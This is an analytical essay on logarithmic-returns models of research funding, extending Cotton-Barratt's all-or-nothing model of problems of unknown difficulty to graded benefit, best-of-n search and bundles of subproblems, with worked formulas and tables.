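# All-or-nothing success and graded benefit in models of logarithmic returns to research

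## The logarithmic model and its all-or-nothing assumption

People who fund research often choose between problems without knowing, even roughly, how much work any of them will take. They commonly assume logarithmic returns, which means that each doubling of the total resources spent on a problem adds the same expected benefit. Going from 1,000 researcher-years to 2,000 is then worth as much as going from 1 to 2, and the value of one more researcher-year is inversely proportional to the total so far. The assumption matters most in effective altruism, a movement that tries to find where money and careers do the most good. Its members use the assumption to compare causes as different as malaria and nuclear fusion.

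The usual derivation makes the strong simplifying assumption that a problem yields no benefit until some unknown amount of work has gone into it, and the full benefit from then on. A lot of research produces some benefit along the way (a vaccine that half works is still worth having), and much of what is called one problem is really several. It is not obvious that returns would still be logarithmic if the model allowed for either of these facts.

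### A threshold in an unknown place

In *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* (2014), Owen Cotton-Barratt gives each problem a difficulty D, the amount of resources needed to solve it. Resources can be measured in dollars, researcher-years or any other unit, as long as it is used consistently. The problem is completely solved once D resources have been put in, "and not at all before that", so the benefit is all-or-nothing. Graded benefit, by contrast, accrues in parts before the problem is fully solved.

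If D were known, the curve of success against resources would be a single step at D, and a planner would only have to choose between spending D and spending nothing. But for a working fusion reactor or a proof of the Goldbach conjecture, nobody could say in advance where the step lay, even to within a factor of ten. A planner can instead draw an expected curve, whose height at each level of spending is the probability that the step lies at or below that level.

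The simplest version uses a log-uniform prior. Someone believes that D lies between a lower bound x and an upper bound y, and has no reason to favour any one doubling in that range over another. On a logarithmic axis this belief is a flat box. Its width is w = ln(y/x), and since the total probability must come to 1, its height is 1/w. The chance of success by the time total resources reach z is the share of the box to the left of z:

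chance of success by z = ln(z/x) / w

The slope of this curve gives the marginal value, meaning the benefit that one more unit of resources adds, with a full solution counted as 1:

marginal value at z = 1 / (zw)

If x = 1 and y = 1,000,000, then w = 13.8. Each doubling of z moves it ln 2, or 0.693, to the right on the logarithmic axis. This is 5.0% of the box's width, so it adds 5.0 percentage points to the chance of success, and crossing the whole range takes about 20 doublings. At z = 1,000, halfway across on the logarithmic axis, the chance of success is 50%, although the planner has spent only a thousandth of what the problem might need.

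| Total resources z | Chance of success by z | Value of one more unit, judged before work starts | Chance that the next doubling succeeds, if everything so far has failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 16.7% | 0.72 points | 6.0% |
| 1,000 | 50.0% | 0.0072 points | 10.0% |
| 100,000 | 83.3% | 0.000072 points | 30.1% |

The last column uses Cotton-Barratt's correction for failure. A team that has spent z and would have recognised success now knows that D is larger than z. It can cut off the part of the box below z and rescale the rest, which raises the marginal value to 1/(z(ln y − ln z)). At z = 1,000 this doubles the estimate. Close to the upper bound the correction becomes too large. A team that has failed with 500,000 units would be certain to succeed within the next doubling, only because the box ends at 1,000,000. A Pareto distribution avoids this because it has a long tail and no upper bound.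 With it, the marginal chance after failure is α/z, where the constant α sets how thick the tail is, and the chance of success in the next doubling stays the same however much the team has already spent. Both versions keep the factor 1/z, which makes the returns logarithmic.

Cotton-Barratt justifies the flat box by considering people so unsure about D that, for any X, they would put at most 30% on D lying between X and 10X. (The example meets this condition, with 16.7% in each factor of ten, but a log-uniform prior that spans less than a factor of about 2,000 would not.) Such people's beliefs, plotted on a logarithmic axis, probably form a smooth, wide hump, which is close to flat over any short stretch. He acknowledges that the approximation is never exactly right, since a curve that was flat everywhere could not be a probability distribution. In the case he draws, the box is seldom wrong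 by much more than a factor of two across the central range.

All of this describes returns ex ante, the curve that someone expects before the difficulty is known. Returns ex post, the curve that actually results, look nothing like it. Suppose that D in the example turns out to be 20,000. The first 19,999 units buy nothing and the next one buys everything. Beforehand, that decisive unit looked to be worth about 0.0004 percentage points, hardly different from its neighbours. No project ever travels along the smooth curve, which is an average over many possible steps, each weighted by how likely it seemed. The smoothness belongs to the planner's beliefs. (For whole fields, which contain many problems, Cotton-Barratt argues that returns can be roughly logarithmic ex post as well.)

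*Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* (2024) uses the same formulas to show how the spread of those beliefs affects the value of added effort. An increase in total effort from z₀ to z₁ adds ln(z₁/z₀)/w to the chance of success, so the gain is smaller when the prior is wider. Suppose that, in the example, the rest of the world spends 1,000 units and a new group adds 100. If the group takes the difficulty to be exactly 1,050, it will credit itself with the entire value of the solution. On the log-uniform prior, its contribution is worth 0.7% of that.

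### What "share of the problem solved" means

Most people who use the logarithmic model encounter it through a framework that scores causes by importance, tractability and neglectedness. Importance is the good that would come from solving the problem. Tractability is the share of the problem that a given proportional increase in resources would solve. Neglectedness is the proportional increase that one more unit of resources represents, which is 1/z when current resources are z. The product of the three is the good done per extra unit. This follows from the definitions, so it holds for any curve of returns. The framework becomes a model of the world only with the added assumption that tractability stays constant as spending grows, which is the same as assuming logarithmic returns.

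In December 2014 Cotton-Barratt derived this product without setting out to reproduce the framework, and he took the match as some evidence for it. Starting from a marginal chance of success of k/z, he found that the benefit of an extra unit now rather than a year later is kB/z, where B is the benefit of having the solution a year sooner. B corresponds to importance, 1/z to neglectedness and k to tractability. For the flat box, k is p/ln(y/z), where p is the probability of success by the time spending reaches y. The logarithm keeps k from varying much. With z = 1 and p fixed, raising y from a million to a trillion only halves k. Tractability can still be close to zero if p is tiny, as for a perpetual motion machine, or if the solution is clearly out of reach for now.

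Cotton-Barratt later turned this into a method for quick estimates in *Make your own cost-effectiveness Fermi estimates for one-off problems* (2014). If spending on a problem grows steadily, the estimate can use annual spending instead of the total spent so far. For fusion, he guessed $5 billion a year in current spending, $1,000 billion a year in benefits from a solution, and a 50% chance of success by the time total spending reaches 100 times its current level. This gives about $22 of benefit per dollar. The figure excludes benefits from anything fusion research discovers before it produces a reactor. Cotton-Barratt lists the solution arriving all at once as one of the assumptions.

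The framework's own wording is looser. *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, defines solvability as the fraction of the remaining problem that one would expect to solve by doubling direct effort. 80,000 Hours developed this quantitative version from a scheme of the funder Coefficient Giving. The fraction can be a chance of full success, as in the search for a malaria vaccine, or a literal part of the problem, as when bednets prevent some of the cases. 80,000 Hours deliberately scores the two alike, so a 10% chance of solving everything counts the same as a certain 10% reduction, but it concedes that people who dislike risk may not value them equally. An earlier announcement, *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems* (2017), leans towards the literal reading and explains solvability by how far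 a doubling of effort might reduce the damage that a problem does.

The ambiguity also affects arguments that build on the framework. In *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range* (2022), Thomas Kwa defines tractability as the expected fraction of a problem that a doubling would solve, then sets the baseline at a 10% chance of solving it. One commenter asks whether he means ten more percentage points of probability or another tenth of a continuous, rather than binary, problem.

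The choice between the two readings makes no difference to a single decision by someone who cares only about expected value, but it does affect what happens afterwards. In the example, spending 1,000 units gives an even chance of all the benefit or none on the all-or-nothing reading, and half the benefit for certain on the graded reading. Failure is also informative only on the all-or-nothing reading. The chance of solving the problem in the doubling after z = 1,000 is 5% at the outset, but rises to 10% if the problem is still unsolved at that point.

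The justification for a logarithmic curve changes too, which seems to me the more serious difference. A log-uniform belief about D supports the first reading but doesn't show how fast the finished part of a problem grows. For that, writers tend to argue that people take the best opportunities first, as 80,000 Hours does. *ITN 201* (2025), a guide to common errors in such estimates, gives much the same explanation for the framework's log-like curve. But this argument shows only that returns diminish. Returns that grew with the square root of spending would also diminish, but each doubling of spending would add more than the last.

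The 2024 post on point estimates describes another difficulty with the all-or-nothing case. If progress means effort on a logarithmic scale, the problem looks equally tractable throughout, but progress has no importance except at the last margin. If progress means the share of the achievable benefit obtained so far, importance is constant, but tractability is zero until the problem is solved. Either way, importance and tractability depend on each other, so multiplying separate averages for them can give a badly wrong answer. The post recommends directly estimating the value of a solution and the chance that extra effort brings it about.

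### Where the model applies

Cotton-Barratt restricts the model to one-off problems of unknown scale. These can be enormously hard to solve the first time but trivial to solve again. The model excludes large but predictable tasks that repeat a known step many times, such as giving every child a laptop or proofreading a long book. The 2024 post adds an intermediate case, the railway. An unfinished line is useless, so the benefit is all-or-nothing, but the builders know the cost to within a factor of two or three. Because this prior is so narrow, the expected benefit curve stays close to a step. Kwa sets aside problems with a linear structure, such as hauling away a pile of trash.

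Breaking a problem into subquestions does not necessarily help with estimating D. If nearly all the difficulty lies in one subquestion, answering the others makes little progress, and the effort spent on them is a poor guide to the effort that remains.

Known costs also make returns depart from the logarithmic pattern. Cotton-Barratt imagines a task of radically unknown difficulty with an added predictable part that costs 1,000. If the unknown part follows the log-uniform example, the first 1,000 units spent have no chance of success. Doubling spending from 1,000 to 2,000 adds 50 percentage points, the next doubling adds 8.0 and the one after that 6.1, with later gains approaching the original 5.0. His other case is a slow but certain method that costs 100,000. Returns are then logarithmic until spending reaches 100,000, when the chance of success jumps from 83.3% to 100%.

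A commenter on Kwa's post argues that the logarithmic curve is "essentially an ignorance prior", and that anyone who understands the structure of a problem can depart from it. The commenter's example is COVID vaccines. Nobody had spent anything on a vaccine when the pandemic began, yet doubling spending from $1 million to $2 million plainly offered no appreciable chance of making one and distributing it to billions of people, while doubling it from $100 billion to $200 billion did.

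The model needs only a small change to allow for problems that may be impossible to solve. Cotton-Barratt advises running it as though a solution exists, then multiplying the result by the probability that one does. *ITN 201* raises a possibility that fits the model less neatly, in which an approach works but can only ever deal with a fraction of the problem, however much money is spent on it.

Cotton-Barratt defends the threshold less than his other assumptions. He does argue that a fixed D is a reasonable stand-in for a world of uneven resources and luck. But when a reader asked whether binary success or failure was a realistic picture of technical progress, he replied that it was "not always a good model" and that he would explore the matter. Ten years later, the appendix to the post on point estimates included the same caveat that a partial solution may be worth something, as may further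 work after the problem counts as solved.

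## One problem of unknown difficulty, with credit for partial progress

We can drop the threshold from the logarithmic model and keep the rest. The problem still has a single unknown difficulty D, and the planner still thinks D is equally likely to lie in any doubling between x and y. But z units of work can now have some value even if D turns out to be larger than z. *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* gives an example near each extreme of how much partial progress is worth. When a charity transfers cash to people in extreme poverty, the next 1% of progress is worth about as much as the previous 1%, even if the work stops there. For a proof of Fermat's last theorem, finishing 99 steps out of 100 is worth far less than finishing them all, unless somebody else supplies the last one.

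The post ends with an invitation to extend its all-or-nothing model. A search found no published version with partial credit, so the partial-credit formulas below are derived from scratch, using only basic calculus.

### A profile in place of the step

The profile g(u) is the share of the full benefit that a team has earned once it has done a share u of the necessary work. It starts at 0, reaches 1 when u = 1 and stays there. After z units of work the share done is z/D, so the benefit is g(z/D). If benefit is all-or-nothing, g(u) stays at 0 until u = 1, while if credit is proportional to work, g(u) = u up to u = 1.

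The expected benefit is the average of g(z/D) over all the difficulties the planner considers possible. Under the log-uniform prior, D has probability density 1/(wD), where w = ln(y/x) as before. Substituting u = z/D in the average gives

expected benefit at z = (1/w) ∫ g(u) du/u, taken from u = z/y to u = z/x

The amount spent now appears only in the limits of the integral, and differentiating gives

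marginal value at z = [g(z/x) − g(z/y)] / (zw)

The first term in the brackets is the credit earned so far if the problem is as easy as it could be, and the second is the credit if it is as hard as it could be. When z is between x and y, the first term equals 1, because the easiest version would already be finished. While z is far below y, the second term is close to 0 for most profiles, because the team would have barely started on the hardest version. This leaves approximately 1/(zw), the all-or-nothing formula, which doesn't depend on the profile. Partial credit therefore changes the two ends of the expected curve but barely changes the slope in the middle.

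The table uses the earlier example, with x = 1 and y = 1,000,000. It compares all-or-nothing benefit with three profiles: one that gives most of the credit late (the square of the share done), one that gives credit in proportion to the share done, and one that gives most of the credit early (the square root of the share done).

| Total resources z | All-or-nothing | Square of share done | Proportional | Square root of share done |
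|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 3.6% | 7.2% | 14.5% |
| 10 | 16.7% | 20.3% | 23.9% | 31.1% |
| 1,000 | 50.0% | 53.6% | 57.2% | 64.0% |
| 100,000 | 83.3% | 86.9% | 89.8% | 93.2% |
| 1,000,000 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Between 10 and 1,000 units, every column rises by about 33 points. With proportional credit, the marginal value is 0.1% below the all-or-nothing figure at 1,000 units and 10% below it at 100,000. The gap is larger when credit comes earlier. On the square-root profile, it is 3% at 1,000 units and 32% at 100,000, because at that point even the hardest version of the problem would have yielded about a third of its benefit.

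In the middle of the range, all-or-nothing and proportional credit give a unit of work almost the same expected value. Under all-or-nothing credit, the thousandth unit receives full credit in the unlikely case that D is exactly 1,000, and none otherwise. Under proportional credit, it receives a smaller amount, 1/D, whenever D is 1,000 or more. About half of its expected value then comes from difficulties between 1,000 and 2,000, and about nine-tenths from those between 1,000 and 10,000.

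The columns differ in height because the planner collects some benefit early. In the middle of the range, this has the same effect as multiplying the resources by a constant. The constant is about 2.7 for proportional credit and about 7.4 for the square-root profile, so 1,000 units with proportional credit are worth as much as about 2,700 with all-or-nothing credit. This gain matters to someone deciding whether a whole programme is worthwhile, but it has almost no effect on the value of the next unit.

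When z is below x, even the easiest version of the problem is unfinished, and the marginal value with proportional credit is (1/x − 1/y)/w. This doesn't depend on z, so returns are linear. In the example, this range covers only the first unit, but for many problems everyone agrees that the minimum difficulty is substantial. Suppose D lies between 1,000 and 1,000,000. The all-or-nothing model gives no value to the first 1,000 units unless more follow. With proportional credit, each of them adds 0.0145 percentage points, and together they provide 14.5% of the benefit. So the choice of model matters most for a new field that nobody expects to finish its work soon.

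The way partial credit is spread over the work has no effect on the middle of the curve only if a tiny share of the work earns a tiny share of the benefit. Sometimes the first small steps earn a good part of it. Suppose that credit begins when a ten-thousandth of the work is done, and that each tenfold increase in the share done from there earns another quarter of the benefit. At 1,000 units, even the hardest version of the problem would already have yielded a quarter of its benefit, so the marginal value is 25% below the all-or-nothing figure. At 100,000 units it is 75% below. The expected benefit at 1,000 units is 81%, and returns diminish faster than logarithmically, so the curve flattens on a logarithmic axis instead of running straight. This happens when the benefit from a single problem is spread over nearly as many powers of ten as the planner's uncertainty about D.

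### Steps as the building blocks of graded benefit

Any benefit profile that never falls is a weighted sum of steps. For example, a team might earn a quarter of the benefit on completing each quarter of the work. Each part of the benefit is then an all-or-nothing problem, and the four difficulties are D/4, D/2, 3D/4 and D. The expected benefit at 1,000 units is 54.3% with these four milestones, 57.0% with a hundred equally spaced milestones, and 57.2% when the benefit is proportional to the work completed.

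This also shows why the slope stays the same. If D is log-uniform between x and y, then D/4 is log-uniform between x/4 and y/4, a range with the same width on a logarithmic axis, so its expected curve is the original straight line moved to the left. A weighted average of parallel lines is another line with the same slope. The average departs from that line only near the ends, where some milestones are still out of reach or others are already certain.

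The milestones all depend on the same D, so luck doesn't average out across them. If the first takes ten times as long as expected, so will the rest. This distinguishes them from subproblems that each have their own difficulty.

Graded credit also makes a single problem slightly less of a gamble than all-or-nothing credit does. After 1,000 units in the example, there is a 50% chance that D was 1,000 or less and the team has earned the whole benefit. In a further third of cases, D is above 10,000 and the team has earned less than a tenth of the benefit. The chance that it has earned between a tenth and nine-tenths is only 16%. The 57% expected benefit is an average over the possible values of D, not a prediction that the problem will be 57% solved. It can be read as such a prediction only if the profile itself has a logarithmic shape and the planner knows D.

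In any single history, benefit under proportional credit rises in a straight line until D and is flat afterwards. If D is 20,000, each of the first twenty blocks of 1,000 units earns 5% of the benefit, whereas under all-or-nothing success the whole benefit arrives at the end. The expected curves for the two cases are nearly parallel, even though they average over very different histories.

### What visible progress does

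The logarithmic curve applies to a planner who cannot see how far the work has progressed. But partial benefits are often visible, and they are evidence about the difficulty D.

Suppose that credit is proportional and that, after 1,000 units, the team measures that it has earned 1% of the benefit. Then D is 100,000, so each of the next 99,000 units will add 0.001 percentage points, and any further units will add nothing. If the team had measured 50%, D would have been 2,000, and each of the next 1,000 units would have added 0.05 points. Either way, expected returns that were logarithmic before the measurement become linear after it, until the problem is solved. The planner's original figure for the marginal value at 1,000 units, 0.0072 points, was an average over all possible values of D, including those for which the problem would already be solved and further work would add nothing.

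This changes how a funder should divide money. Take two problems with equal benefits, each with 1,000 units already spent. A funder who knows only the two logarithmic curves will split the next 1,000 units evenly, because returns diminish on both. If measurements then show that one problem has a difficulty of 2,000 and the other 100,000, the even split earns 25.5 points in total, while giving everything to the easier problem finishes it and earns 50.

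*Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* uses a pile of trash as its example of linear returns, and a research problem with observable progress is similar. One commenter doubts that returns are linear even for the trash, because only so many trucks fit into a backyard. That objection is about speed, since returns can be linear in total work and still diminish if someone tries to do all the work at once.

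The D inferred from a measurement depends heavily on the profile. Suppose a team has earned 10% of the benefit after 1,000 units of work. If credit is proportional to the work, D is 10,000. If credit follows the square root of the work, the team has done only 1% of the work and D is 100,000. If credit follows the square of the work, D is about 3,200. The profile also determines how the benefit grows from there. In the square-root case, doubling the work to 2,000 units raises the benefit only from 10% to 14%.

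The number of finished parts also doesn't necessarily measure the share of work done. A team that had answered nine of ten subquestions after 1,000 units might estimate D at about 1,100 units, but if the last subquestion needed another 99,000, D would be 100,000. Cotton-Barratt's warning that one subquestion may account for nearly all the difficulty therefore applies to progress reports too.

A rough measurement is still useful. If the team can tell only that it has done between 0.1% and 10% of the work, D is between 10,000 and 1,000,000. With proportional credit and a flat prior over that range, each of the next 9,000 units adds about 0.002 points, so returns are linear until total spending has grown tenfold and become logarithmic only after that. People often have at least this much information. Cotton-Barratt remarks that someone with no good idea of how hard fusion is can still be nearly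 certain that an extra $100 today will not solve it today. He thinks this is less of a problem for the logarithmic model than it seems, because decisions depend on the difference extra resources make over the whole course of a project, and a stretch with little chance of success hardly affects that difference.

Returns to research can be smooth even when the benefit is all-or-nothing and the difficulty is known. In a comment on *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty*, Cotton-Barratt points out that extra work often brings forward a solution that would have come anyway. If a field does 1,000 units of work a year, one extra unit at any time before the solution brings it forward by a thousandth of a year, or about nine hours. A hundred extra units bring it forward by about five weeks, so the benefit is proportional to the extra work. Cotton-Barratt's main exception is a problem that someone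 must solve by a particular date, since a solution that arrives a day late may be worth nothing.

### The best result found so far

Some research has no finishing point. A plant breeder looks for a variety with a higher yield, and the benefit at any time is the quality of the best variety found so far. More work can always improve on it, so there is no D to measure progress against.

Evenson and Kislev (1976), in *A Stochastic Model of Applied Research*, treated applied research as repeated draws from a fixed probability distribution, with the researcher keeping the best draw. The idea came from their study of sugarcane. Breeders at a station in Barbados crossed plants at random from 1880 and released ten important commercial varieties between 1902 and 1912, but only one between 1914 and 1928. In 1929 they began to choose the parent plants for particular traits, and by 1939 this programme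 had produced 14 important varieties. The first five took about 1,800 seedlings each and the next nine about 2,700 each. Over the same decade, the old programme needed 13,000 seedlings per success.

Part of this pattern follows from counting alone. If n tries are independent and come from the same distribution, whatever its shape, each is equally likely to be the best, so the chance that the latest one sets a record is 1/n. The expected number of records is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n, which is close to ln n + 0.58. That is 2.9 after 10 tries, 5.2 after 100 and 7.5 after 1,000. Kortum (1994) used this result in *A Model of Research, Patenting, and Productivity Growth* to explain why patenting in the United States had stayed roughly flat while the number of researchers grew. In his model only a record-breaking idea earns a patent, so a steady flow of patents requires ever more research.

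The distribution of quality across tries affects how large each improvement is, and this determines the returns. Suppose that the quality of a try follows an exponential distribution, in which each further step up in quality cuts the number of tries that reach it by the same proportion. A new record then beats the old one by the same average amount, however high the old one was. The nth try adds 1/n times that amount on average, so the expected best result grows logarithmically. Kortum notes that only the exponential distribution has this property. If records instead beat their predecessors by a constant percentage on average, however good the predecessor, the distribution must be a Pareto, and the expected best result grows as a power of n.

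| Quality of a single try | Expected best of 10 | Best of 100 | Best of 1,000 | Growth with n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.999 | Stops at the upper bound |
| Normal, mean 0, standard deviation 1 | 1.54 | 2.51 | 3.24 | Roughly the square root of ln n |
| Exponential, mean 1 | 2.93 | 5.19 | 7.49 | ln n |
| Pareto, minimum 1, exponent 2 | 5.68 | 17.7 | 56.1 | Square root of n |

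In *Recipes and Economic Growth*, Jones (2022) derives these growth rates from one theorem. After K tries from any continuous distribution, the chance that the next one beats the current best is about 1/K, apart from random variation. The best result therefore grows just fast enough to keep K times the probability of exceeding it stable. With an exponential tail, the best result grows with the logarithm of K, and with a Pareto tail with exponent β, it grows with K to the power 1/β. The best draw from a log-normal distribution grows faster than any logarithm of K but slower than any positive power of K. With the Gompertz distribution, which demographers use for human lifespans, the best draw grows only with the logarithm of the logarithm of K.

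A more general result, in *Better than logarithmic returns to reasoning*, a forum post on whether thinking longer pays off, puts a ceiling on this kind of search. Let M(t) be the average of e^(tX), where X is the quality of one try and t is a positive number for which this average is finite. The exponential of t times the expected best is at most the average of e^(t × best), by Jensen's inequality. That average can't exceed the sum of the averages for all n tries, which is n × M(t). Taking logarithms gives

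expected best of n ≤ [ln n + ln M(t)] / t

With t fixed, the right-hand side grows only with ln n, so returns are at most logarithmic. For the standard normal distribution, the best choice of t gives an upper bound of √(2 ln n), which is 3.72 after 1,000 tries, while the true value is 3.24. The argument fails for a Pareto distribution because M(t) is infinite for every positive t. Returns can then grow faster, but the post points out that a searcher can exploit a heavy tail only by reliably recognising which exceptional candidates are better, and the proof assumes that selection is perfect.

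The post also considers searches that look several steps ahead. If each level of a search tree brings the same gain but has ten times as many branches as the last, searching a million branches reaches a depth of six. If better judgement leaves only three options at each level, the same effort reaches a depth of between twelve and thirteen. The improvement is large, but returns are still logarithmic. In another model, the promise of different lines of inquiry spans many orders of magnitude. If each line is half as promising as the one before and all cost the same, the first three yield 87.5% of what there is to find. These returns are worse than logarithmic, though the post acknowledges that this result is largely built into the model's assumptions.

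All these results assume a fixed distribution, but the Barbados breeders escaped diminishing returns by changing theirs. Evenson and Kislev represent basic research as a steady upward shift of the whole distribution. In their exponential case with mean 1, suppose that a team makes one try a year and the distribution moves up by 0.1 a year. The further the best result is above the bottom of the distribution, the harder it is to improve on, so the gap settles at about 2.3 and the best result then rises by 0.1 a year on average. Making two tries a year would cause a one-time increase in the gap, to about 3.0, but the best result would then still rise by 0.1 a year. So returns to more intensive testing remain roughly logarithmic, but equal spending each year brings equal progress, which makes total returns linear over time. Without the shift, the expected gain from a try eventually falls below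 its cost and the search ends. But Evenson and Kislev assume that basic knowledge advances at a constant rate. If basic research had diminishing returns of its own, progress would slow over time.

Jones reaches linear returns in a different way. He finds it "slightly uncomfortable to have to assume" a Pareto distribution just to explain steady economic growth. He imagines ideas as recipes that either include or leave out each of N ingredients, which makes 2^N possible recipes. If recipe quality is exponentially distributed with mean 1, the best recipe has an expected quality of 7.5 with 10 ingredients, 14.4 with 20 and 21.4 with 30. Each new ingredient doubles the number of recipes and adds about 0.7 to the expected quality of the best one. Returns are therefore logarithmic in recipes but linear in ingredients, and the result depends on which of the two takes up the researcher's time. Thirty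 ingredients make about a billion recipes, but Jones suggests that people can dismiss most bad combinations quickly, much as chess grandmasters sort through possible lines of play, and that only good ideas take long to evaluate. That seems plausible for chicken ice cream, his example of a bad combination (which he credits to George Akerlof), but much less so for sugarcane, where the breeder has to grow the plant.

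The scale used to measure quality can matter as much as the search itself. The natural logarithm of a Pareto variable with exponent 2 is an exponential variable with mean one half. If the yields of new varieties followed the Pareto row of the table, the expected best yield would grow with the square root of the number of tries, but the expected logarithm of the best yield would grow with ln n. *Better than logarithmic returns to reasoning* attaches this caveat to its examples of AI systems that seem to gain equally from each doubling of computation. To decide which kind of returns matters, a planner has to know which scale tracks the benefit, and can't learn that from a theory of search.

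At the extreme, only results above a fixed bar have any value, so the problem is all-or-nothing again. If each try has a known chance of one in 1,000 of clearing the bar, the chance of success is 1.0% after 10 tries, 9.5% after 100 and 63% after 1,000. Returns are almost linear at first and then level off. They become logarithmic only if the planner's uncertainty about the chance per try spans several powers of ten. When that chance is log-uniform between one in a million and 1, its inverse takes the place of D, and luck can be treated as another profile, with g(u) close to 1 − e^(−u). The expected chance of success after 1,000 tries is 54%, compared with 50% for a fixed threshold, but the marginal value differs by only about 0.1%. In this case, at least, luck matters little, as Cotton-Barratt expected.

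## Many subproblems whose benefits add up

Unlike the milestones of a single problem, the subproblems in a bundle each have their own difficulty, and each contributes its own part of the benefit. If there are many independent subproblems and none is worth far more than the rest, good and bad luck mostly cancel out, and the returns that actually result come close to the curve expected beforehand. That curve is still roughly logarithmic. Bundling therefore makes returns smoother, but doesn't by itself make them more linear. (All of this assumes that the benefits simply add up. A bundle that is worth nothing until someone solves every part behaves differently.)

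### Fields of disparate problems

Cotton-Barratt followed his post on single problems with one about whole areas of work. Research fields are his main example, but he also mentions lobbying for a range of related policies and making successive improvements in an industry. He argues that returns in such areas tend to be logarithmic ex post as well as ex ante. (He discusses real data separately, in *The law of logarithmic returns* (2015).)

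The argument rests on three assumptions. First, the difficulties of the problems are spread fairly evenly on a logarithmic scale across several powers of ten. Second, benefits are unrelated to difficulty. Third, benefits are not too heavy-tailed, which rules out fields where one discovery is worth far more than the next biggest. Cotton-Barratt thinks these assumptions describe many fields fairly well, although he acknowledges that the simplest breakthroughs sometimes bring the largest benefits.

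Returns also depend on the order in which people tackle the problems. Suppose they know how difficult each problem is, but not what it is worth, and always take the easiest one left. If the field has as many problems with difficulties between 100 and 1,000 as between 10 and 100, the harder group costs about ten times as much to finish. Because benefit is unrelated to difficulty, the two groups provide about the same benefit. Each tenfold increase in total spending then buys the same benefit, so returns are logarithmic.

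People who also know the benefits can do better by first taking the problems with the highest ratio of benefit to cost. As long as benefits vary much less than difficulties, these ratios also spread fairly evenly over several powers of ten, and the same argument gives logarithmic returns over a central range. Within that range, the extra knowledge raises the curve without changing its slope, so a doubling of spending adds the same amount as it does when people take the easiest problems first. If half the problems at every level of difficulty are worth 1 each and the other half are worth 10 each, taking the easiest first requires about 1.5 times the resources to achieve the same total benefit in the middle of the range.

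People who know nothing about the problems can only work on all of them in parallel, with equal resources for each. They finish the problems from easiest to hardest, but much of their spending goes into problems they are still far from solving. Cotton-Barratt expects real fields to fall between this approach and the best-ratio order, since researchers know something about their problems but not everything.

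He tested parallel work in a spreadsheet, using a field of 100 problems of equal benefit. The first has difficulty 1, and each later one is 1.05 times as hard as the one before, so the hardest has difficulty 125. He gives the total difficulty as 2,484, but that is the sum of the first 99 problems; all 100 come to 2,610. Because the benefits are equal, taking the problems with the best ratio of benefit to difficulty first means taking the easiest first.

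| Total resources spent | Solved, easiest first | Cost of the next problem | Solved, in parallel | Further cost of the next problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 49 | 10.9 | 16 | 8.7 |
| 1,000 | 80 | 49.6 | 58 | 33.9 |
| 2,000 | 94 | 98.1 | 81 | 47.1 |

When people take the easiest problem first, the next problem always requires 1 unit plus a twentieth of the total used on finished problems. This requirement almost exactly doubles as the total rises from 1,000 to 2,000 units, so marginal value halves, as it would with logarithmic returns. When people work on the problems in parallel, marginal value falls by a factor of about 4 between 200 and 1,000 units, compared with 5 for logarithmic returns, and by a factor of only about 1.4 between 1,000 and 2,000 units, compared with 2.

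The field is running out of problems. In parallel work, every unsolved problem has to receive another 5% before the easiest of them is finished. The further cost is therefore 5% of the difficulty just reached, multiplied by the number of problems still unsolved. Between 1,000 and 2,000 units, the difficulty reached triples, but the number unsolved drops from 42 to 19. Cotton-Barratt also tried 200 problems with the same spacing, which leaves about 150 unsolved after 2,000 units. He found that marginal value then falls by a factor of 1.9 over the doubling. (Recalculating without rounding to whole problems gives 1.97.)

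He doubts that the distortion matters much in practice, calling it "more an artefact of the model than a description of real-world behaviour". He suggests it might apply to the classification of finite simple groups in mathematics, but says most fields gain questions as work goes on. That seems right, but if some of the new questions are easy, researchers will keep finding problems that take little work to solve, and marginal value will again fall more slowly than the logarithmic model predicts.

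ABlank's forum post *pareto distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility* shows how the slope depends on the mix of opportunities. ABlank assumes that funders take the most cost-effective opportunities first, and that the amount they can spend at each level of cost-effectiveness follows a power law. Marginal value is then proportional to total spending raised to the power −η, where η is a constant, and economists call such returns isoelastic. When η = 1, returns are logarithmic, and a tenfold increase in total spending cuts marginal value to a tenth.

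Cotton-Barratt first replied that his own model assumed a different distribution. ABlank pointed out that the spreadsheet example, translated into these terms, has the mix that gives η = 1, and Cotton-Barratt agreed. But η can be quite different elsewhere. In 2021 the funder Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, used η = 0.375 to model returns to spending by the charity evaluator GiveWell. At that value, doubling total spending lowers marginal value by only 23%, and cutting it to a tenth takes about a 460-fold increase in spending. Cotton-Barratt thinks something like this may suit cases where there are many ways to do a little good with money. He still leans towards a log-uniform model for the difficulty of important breakthroughs, but is less sure about opportunities to fund research, since there could be any amount of mediocre research to pay for.

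The curve would also change if benefit were linked to difficulty. Suppose that a problem 100 times as hard is typically worth 10 times as much. If researchers solve the easiest problems first, total benefit then grows with the square root of spending, and each doubling of spending divides marginal value by 1.4. If the harder problem is instead worth a tenth as much, each doubling divides marginal value by 2.8.

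### Why bundling leaves the expected slope alone

A field whose problems have known difficulties can have logarithmic returns because those difficulties are spread out. A single problem can also have logarithmic returns because its difficulty is unknown. A bundle of subproblems with unknown difficulties combines these two cases.

Let there be n independent subproblems with a total benefit of B, divided equally among them. Each has a difficulty that is log-uniform between x and y, with w = ln(y/x). A funder splits total resources R evenly, so each subproblem receives R/n. The chance of solving any one of them is ln(R/(nx))/w, and solving it is worth B/n. Adding up all n gives

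expected benefit = B ln(R/(nx)) / w

expected marginal value = B / (Rw)

The second line is the single-problem formula with total resources R and benefit B, and it doesn't contain n, the number of subproblems. In the first line, n appears only inside the logarithm, so it moves the curve sideways without changing its slope. The derivation requires R/n to lie between x and y, but it doesn't require the subproblems to be independent, because expected values add up even when the subproblems are correlated.

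Suppose the earlier problem, with a difficulty between 1 and 1,000,000, consists of 100 subproblems. Each has 1% of the benefit and a difficulty range one-hundredth as large, from 0.01 to 10,000. If the funder spends 1,000 units, each subproblem gets 10, which is halfway across its range on a logarithmic axis. The expected benefit is 50%, and one more unit adds 0.0072 percentage points, the same as for the undivided problem.

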